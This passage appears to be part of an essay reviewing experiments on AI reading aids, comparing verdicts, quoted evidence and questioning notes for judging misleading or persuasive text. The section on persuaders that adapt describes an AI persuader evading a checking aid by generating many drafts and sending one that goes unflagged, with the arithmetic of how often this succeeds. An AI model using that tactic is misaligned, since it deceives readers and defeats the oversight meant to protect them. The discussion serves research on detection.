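Quotations without a judgment were the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy overall. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and judgments did better when it was right, but they also accepted its mistakes. Several warnings in the interface that the material could mislead didn't prevent this over-reliance.

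In another version, one AI argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it was inaccurate. This caused no detectable over-reliance, but it didn't help people. Search results without selected quotations had no effect, possibly because people ignored them. Withholding a verdict therefore isn't enough to help people. The useful version also picked out the few sentences worth reading, much as a note can direct a parent to Northfield's missing record.

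The comparison also counts against the non-verdict aid in one respect. On the figures above, even if accuracy with the AI's judgments fell to 50% when the AI was wrong, showing them would produce more correct answers overall whenever the AI was right more than two-thirds of the time. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time across their whole set of sentences, compared with 75.1% for unaided people. Someone who only wanted to know whether a sentence was accurate would often do better to take the verdict. The best accuracy, 91.3%, came from letting the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and having people decide the rest by majority vote with the help of quotations.

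In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed a similar idea for decisions in general, called "evaluative AI". It gives evidence for and against each option and doesn't need to recommend one. The person chooses which options to examine and when.

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes a test in which 302 people estimated whether houses had a low, medium or high price. An AI model gave the wrong price category for half of the 12 houses. One group saw its recommendation with an explanation, another saw the explanation alone, and a third saw evidence for and against all three prices.

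| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed with the model when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Explanation without the recommendation | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for and against every price | 53.3% | 24.4% |

People agreed with the model's mistakes far less often when its recommendation was hidden. But those who saw an unlabelled explanation also missed much of the benefit when the model was right, apparently because they couldn't tell what the evidence was for. Showing the evidence for every price avoided most of this loss. It also produced the best-calibrated answers, meaning people were more confident when they were right. The 53.3% figure is hard to interpret on its own, because no group worked without the model and some people would have made the same mistakes anyway.

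A second test was less encouraging. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. One of the five groups had no help. Kornowicz scored the estimates by their average squared error, so lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

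| What people saw | Average error |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 |
| No help | 0.200 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 |

The differences were not statistically significant, so the ranking may be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that evaluative AI helped. Only 63% of the people who could request evidence opened all of it in every round, even though accurate estimates earned them more money. This is a reason not to hide a reading aid's notes behind a button.

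Both studies used numerical evidence about how much each feature, such as a house's age, affected the model's prediction, which people can't check for themselves. A parent who reads that the reply omits Northfield's record can confirm it in seconds, so a non-verdict note may be easier to use well.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict on whether it was true. Participants could click to read two documents that the system had used. They then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. They used it 73% of the time when it was correct and 36% of the time when it was wrong.

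Participants said they had relied on the documents more often than on anything else, and 64% opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that provided links to outside sources, only 10 to 28% of people clicked on them. Making the evidence easy to reach seems to matter a good deal. However, participants checked less when the AI gave an explanation. Only 55 to 57% of them opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who had no explanation. All participants saw the verdict and could open the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done without either.

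Explaining a verdict can also make people rely on it more without improving their decisions. In an experiment with 320 people, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* compared AI predictions about students' results and people's incomes with and without a written explanation. A neutral explanation made people follow the AI more often but left their accuracy unchanged. In an exploratory analysis, reliance rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones.

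### Questions in place of explanations

An aid can also prompt people to think without supplying evidence. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), 204 people judged whether statements on divisive social topics were logically valid. An AI system gave some an explanation and others the same information as a question. People recognised logically flawed statements better with questions than with explanations or no feedback.

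This is some of the better evidence for a note such as "How many head teachers has Northfield had?" The participants' task was also closer to judging an argument than the tasks in the fact-checking studies. But the AI system was always correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would resist a misleading question. People could also have caught more flawed statements by becoming more suspicious of all statements, unless they continued to accept the valid ones.

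A general prompt to think harder does less. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy prompt widened the gap between true and false claims by only 0.12 points, which was not significant. Kornowicz describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people had to request the AI's recommendation or wait for it. This reduced over-reliance but didn't improve their decisions compared with an ordinary AI system that explained its advice.

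None of the experiments described so far tested implied conclusions. Participants judged factual sentences, house prices, incomes, exam results or the validity of statements, and they always knew which claim to judge. A reader who takes a hint from the school reply may not realise that there is a claim to judge. The experiments therefore did not test whether an aid helps readers notice an implied claim, which is where a non-verdict aid would differ most from a fact-checker. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which compares ways of helping people judge AI output, suggests that future work study explanations that give evidence without prescribing a decision.

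### Judging without the aid

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news items with images were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, judged them again, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points while people were using it. Their accuracy alone on new items fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

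The fall looks like dependence, but other explanations are possible. All 67 participants used the chatbot, so nobody knows how a group without it would have changed. They judged the new items at the end of a 40-minute session, when they may have been tired. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they had talked to the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could easily be chance. The safest conclusion is that practice with the chatbot didn't teach them to detect fakes, though it is less certain that it made them worse.

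The chatbot was also poorly suited to teaching people to judge for themselves. It was instructed to persuade them of the right answer, and the researchers had removed the items it classified wrongly before the study began, so participants had good reason to defer to it. When they started with a wrong answer, they changed it in 81% of conversations.

People might learn more from an aid that withholds the answer. Kornowicz cites a 2022 experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people who saw an explanation without a recommendation made better decisions and learned more. Similarly, Rani and colleagues found that participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes before they got AI help in each session, while those whose chatbot gave the answer at the start tended to be worse. These correlations are among many that the researchers calculated, and people who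 were already good at the task may simply have prompted more questions.

Kornowicz's own results suggest that people can leave the work to an aid even when it gives no recommendation. Participants without help mentioned an average of 3.1 personal characteristics, such as age or education, when describing how they made their estimates. Those who could request evidence for and against mentioned 1.6. The AI had picked out what mattered, and people seem to have thought less about the rest. A parent who relies on notes might likewise stop looking for gaps that the notes don't mention.

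Help can also stop being useful as people improve. In Jain and colleagues' later experiments, the participants had more practice, and their unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The selected quotations no longer helped them on difficult sentences, and the full output with judgments and confidence scores now made them less accurate than working alone. A reading aid might therefore show experienced readers fewer notes, or let them guess before showing its note.

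### When an AI system wrote the text

Many of the texts that matter here come from AI systems, and a developer's simplest precaution is to label them as AI-written. The experiments on labelled posts showed that these labels make people more doubtful, but a parent may distrust an assistant and still come away thinking that Eastgate is unstable. A label that appears on every AI reply also can't help readers tell a sound reply from a misleading one, because it only changes how readily they believe AI replies in general.

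Warnings about reliance may do slightly better. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* describes a 2025 comparison by Bo and colleagues, in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to help people rely on a language model more appropriately. Other methods reduced over-reliance but slowed people down. With Jain and colleagues' warnings, however, people still followed the AI when it was wrong. A parent might get more from a note that identifies the missing figure than from a reminder that AI can make mistakes, because the note gives them something specific to check.

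The aid also runs on a model, which can itself be misled. A developer might try to protect it by telling it to be wary of persuasion. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tested warnings and similar measures on three language models that had to judge whether claims were credible. Most of the measures changed the models' thresholds more than their ability to tell true from false. On GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, warnings moved the threshold by more than 0.3 but raised AUC by less than 0.035. The exceptions included a plain instruction to be sceptical, which raised the same model's AUC by 0.094, and a simple forewarning, which raised Gemma-2-27B's by 0.061. An aid with a shifted threshold would find implied claims and steering even in texts that contain neither.

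#### An aid built on the persuader's model

Using one model both to write replies and to check them creates a further risk. If the model works from the false premise that Northfield has had a single head teacher, it may leave the figure out of its reply as unimportant. When it later acts as the aid, it may miss the omission because of the same error. The parent would then take the lack of a warning as a second opinion, although the same model wrote the reply.

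Two judges help each other only to the extent that they make different mistakes. In Jain and colleagues' study, people and AI together beat either alone, partly because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on sentences that were difficult for the AI. An aid built on another company's model would probably share fewer of the persuader's blind spots, but it would still share some because companies train their models on much of the same text. Developers could measure the overlap by planting gaps in replies from several models and recording which gaps each aid missed.

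#### Errors that the reader can't see

Readers can catch some of an aid's mistakes by checking its notes against the text, which is easier if each note quotes the words it describes. Jain and colleagues similarly guaranteed that their quotations came word for word from the web page.

A missing note leaves readers nothing to check, and misleading evidence can be just as hard to detect. *From Evidence to Decision* describes a house whose true price was high, but the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price. Every participant chose medium, though nobody had recommended that answer. The selected evidence misled them, as a wrong verdict could have.

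The wording of the original text can make such errors harder to notice. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) reports that emotional framing by AI makes people worse at detecting fallacies. If this holds for the texts being read, readers would have the most trouble correcting the aid on emotionally worded texts, where they also most need its help.

#### Persuaders that adapt

A persuader can also learn to evade the aid. Guo and colleagues point out that their catalogue of strategies could help someone write more persuasive falsehoods as well as resist them. When Modzelewski and colleagues told models to persuade subtly, the results were much harder for automatic detectors to spot.

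An AI system could do this without understanding the aid at all. Suppose an aid flags 80% of misleading replies, and a persuader writes ten drafts, runs the aid on each and sends one that it didn't flag. If each draft has an independent 20% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The aid would then flag only about 11% of the misleading replies that reached readers. A persuader that runs on the same model as the aid might achieve this without access to the aid, by checking which of its own drafts look suspicious. If the reader's aid ran on a different model, and its misses were unrelated to those of the persuader's model, it would still flag 80% of the misleading replies that passed the persuader's own check.

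Adaptation isn't always harmful. The easiest way to avoid a note about Northfield's missing record is to include the record, which would improve the reply. A developer should therefore prefer notes that a writer can avoid only by improving the text. Notes about emotive words fail this test, because a writer can replace the words and leave the misleading selection of facts unchanged.

### The missing experiment

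Testing premise 4 directly would require real readers, persuasive text from an AI system and at least three groups, who would read the same replies with no aid, with non-verdict notes or with verdicts. Researchers could prepare it as follows:

1. Have a language model write replies that each favour one option without recommending it outright, on subjects such as schools, phone contracts and local planning disputes.
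2. Make half of the replies sound and half misleading. A sound reply about schools would give both staffing records, and a misleading one would leave out a record that reverses the comparison.
3. Use a separate panel of readers to confirm that people draw the intended conclusion from both kinds.
4. Make one in five of the notes and verdicts wrong, on the same replies for both groups. A wrong note might overlook a missing record or attribute a claim that the reply doesn't convey.
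5. Ask participants how well each reply supports the option it favours, before and after they see the note or verdict.
6. Two weeks later, ask all three groups to judge new replies without help.

The ratings from step 5 would give an AUC for each group, which would show whether the notes improved judgment or only moved the threshold. The planted errors would measure over-reliance, and the final session would show how well people judged without help. The unaided group would have had the same practice, providing the comparison that Rani and colleagues lacked.

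A fourth group should read a neutral summary of each reply, because any note makes people spend longer on a text and perhaps reread it, which might improve their judgment whatever the note contains. If summaries improved judgment as much as non-verdict notes did, stating the implied claim would have added nothing.

The experiment would need roughly 2,800 people in four groups. In Guo and colleagues' study, the full briefing's overall advantage over no briefing was about 0.15 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size between two groups, researchers would need roughly 700 people in each. They would need more people to find out whether notes help most on unfamiliar subjects.

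Premise 4 would fail if readers with non-verdict notes rejected more sound replies along with the misleading ones, or accepted more of both. The results could also be mixed, with readers who saw verdicts more accurate overall and readers who saw notes better at resisting errors and at judging alone. The experiment could then show how much accuracy people gave up for that independence, but not how much they should give up. A parent choosing a school might want to keep the decision, while someone checking a medicine dose would probably prefer the more accurate answer.
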